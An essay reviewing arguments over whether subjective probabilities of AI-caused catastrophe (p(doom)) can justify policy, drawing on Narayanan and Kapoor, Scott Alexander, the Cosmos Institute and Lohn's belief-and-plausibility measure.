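Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that there are only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar cases, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting deaths from present AI wouldn't help, because people are worried about future technology. The second is to use a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate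 the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but there is no such theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

A good forecasting record also doesn't help much with very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never states a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster scores better. An excellent record therefore can't show whether someone's 1% should be one in a million.

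Their conclusion is only about government policy. A state that restricts people, for example by limiting the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they can examine, and an expert's hunch doesn't provide that. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. The accusation misses their point, because they say they largely agree with Scott Alexander's defence of such probabilities.

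Alexander (2024), in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, argues that percentages are a finer vocabulary than "likely" and "unlikely". "Very unlikely" describes both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy, though the second is less likely. A percentage also doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows. A fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of heads, and anyone who wants to know how good the evidence is can ask. Skilled forecasters' numbers are also useful to people making decisions, and if someone refuses to call them probabilities, Alexander would use them in the same way under another name. His own probability that AI will destroy all humans before 2100 is 20%.

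Alexander is less convincing when he says that someone with no knowledge should put the chance that AI can destroy the world at 50%. If that person divides the possibilities into "can destroy it", "can only damage it" and "can do neither", the same reasoning gives a probability of one third. Alexander thinks nobody knows so little, but the less evidence people have, the more their answer depends on how they describe the options.

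The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* answers the shmrobability argument. If p(doom) is rough shorthand, people should stop using it in calculations about where to spend money. If it is a serious input to policy, it has to be testable, and it isn't, because a 30% forecast is compatible with both catastrophe and survival. The same is true of a single rain forecast, but hundreds of them can show that a forecaster is unreliable. The essay points out that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on a probability, by funding several approaches and choosing cheap, reversible measures.

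Such a government doesn't state a probability, but its spending still implies something about one. Suppose that it would pay $1 trillion to prevent a certain catastrophe, and a $1 billion programme would remove a tenth of the risk. The programme is worth its cost if the risk is at least 1%:

0.1 × 0.01 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

Both 3% and 30% justify the programme, so the government doesn't have to choose between them, but it does have to choose between 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%. A PhD researcher quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommends starting with the probability at which a decision would change, because people in policy discussions care about p(doom) mainly for the decisions it affects.

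Doing nothing also needs a justification. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and they expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk. A reader objected that if nobody knows the probability, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that good policies should also help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom. That is a principle about government, so better forecasts couldn't confirm or refute it.

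### Saying how much is unknown

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggests asking, alongside the probability, how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He imagines a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden faces. Only one face in six definitely has a star, so his measure of "belief" in a star is 17%. The three hidden faces could have stars too, which would make four in six, so its "plausibility" is 67%. Judging from the visible faces alone, the probability is one in three.

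Someone who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may think she knows nearly everything relevant or almost nothing. Lohn shows that the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project could agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and disagree only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown.

His method doesn't make the numbers any better founded, as he acknowledges. Its results can also depend heavily on how people interpret the rest of an expert's answer, the part not assigned to catastrophe. When he combines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe, the resulting belief is 32% if the rest of each answer means "I don't know". If it means "I'm certain it won't happen", one standard rule gives 4%.

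Someone who has to bet on the die before seeing the hidden faces still needs a single probability, because she can't decide from 17% and 67% alone whether to pay 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the die lands on a star. But if she can pay to see the hidden faces first, the gap between the two figures shows how much she could learn.
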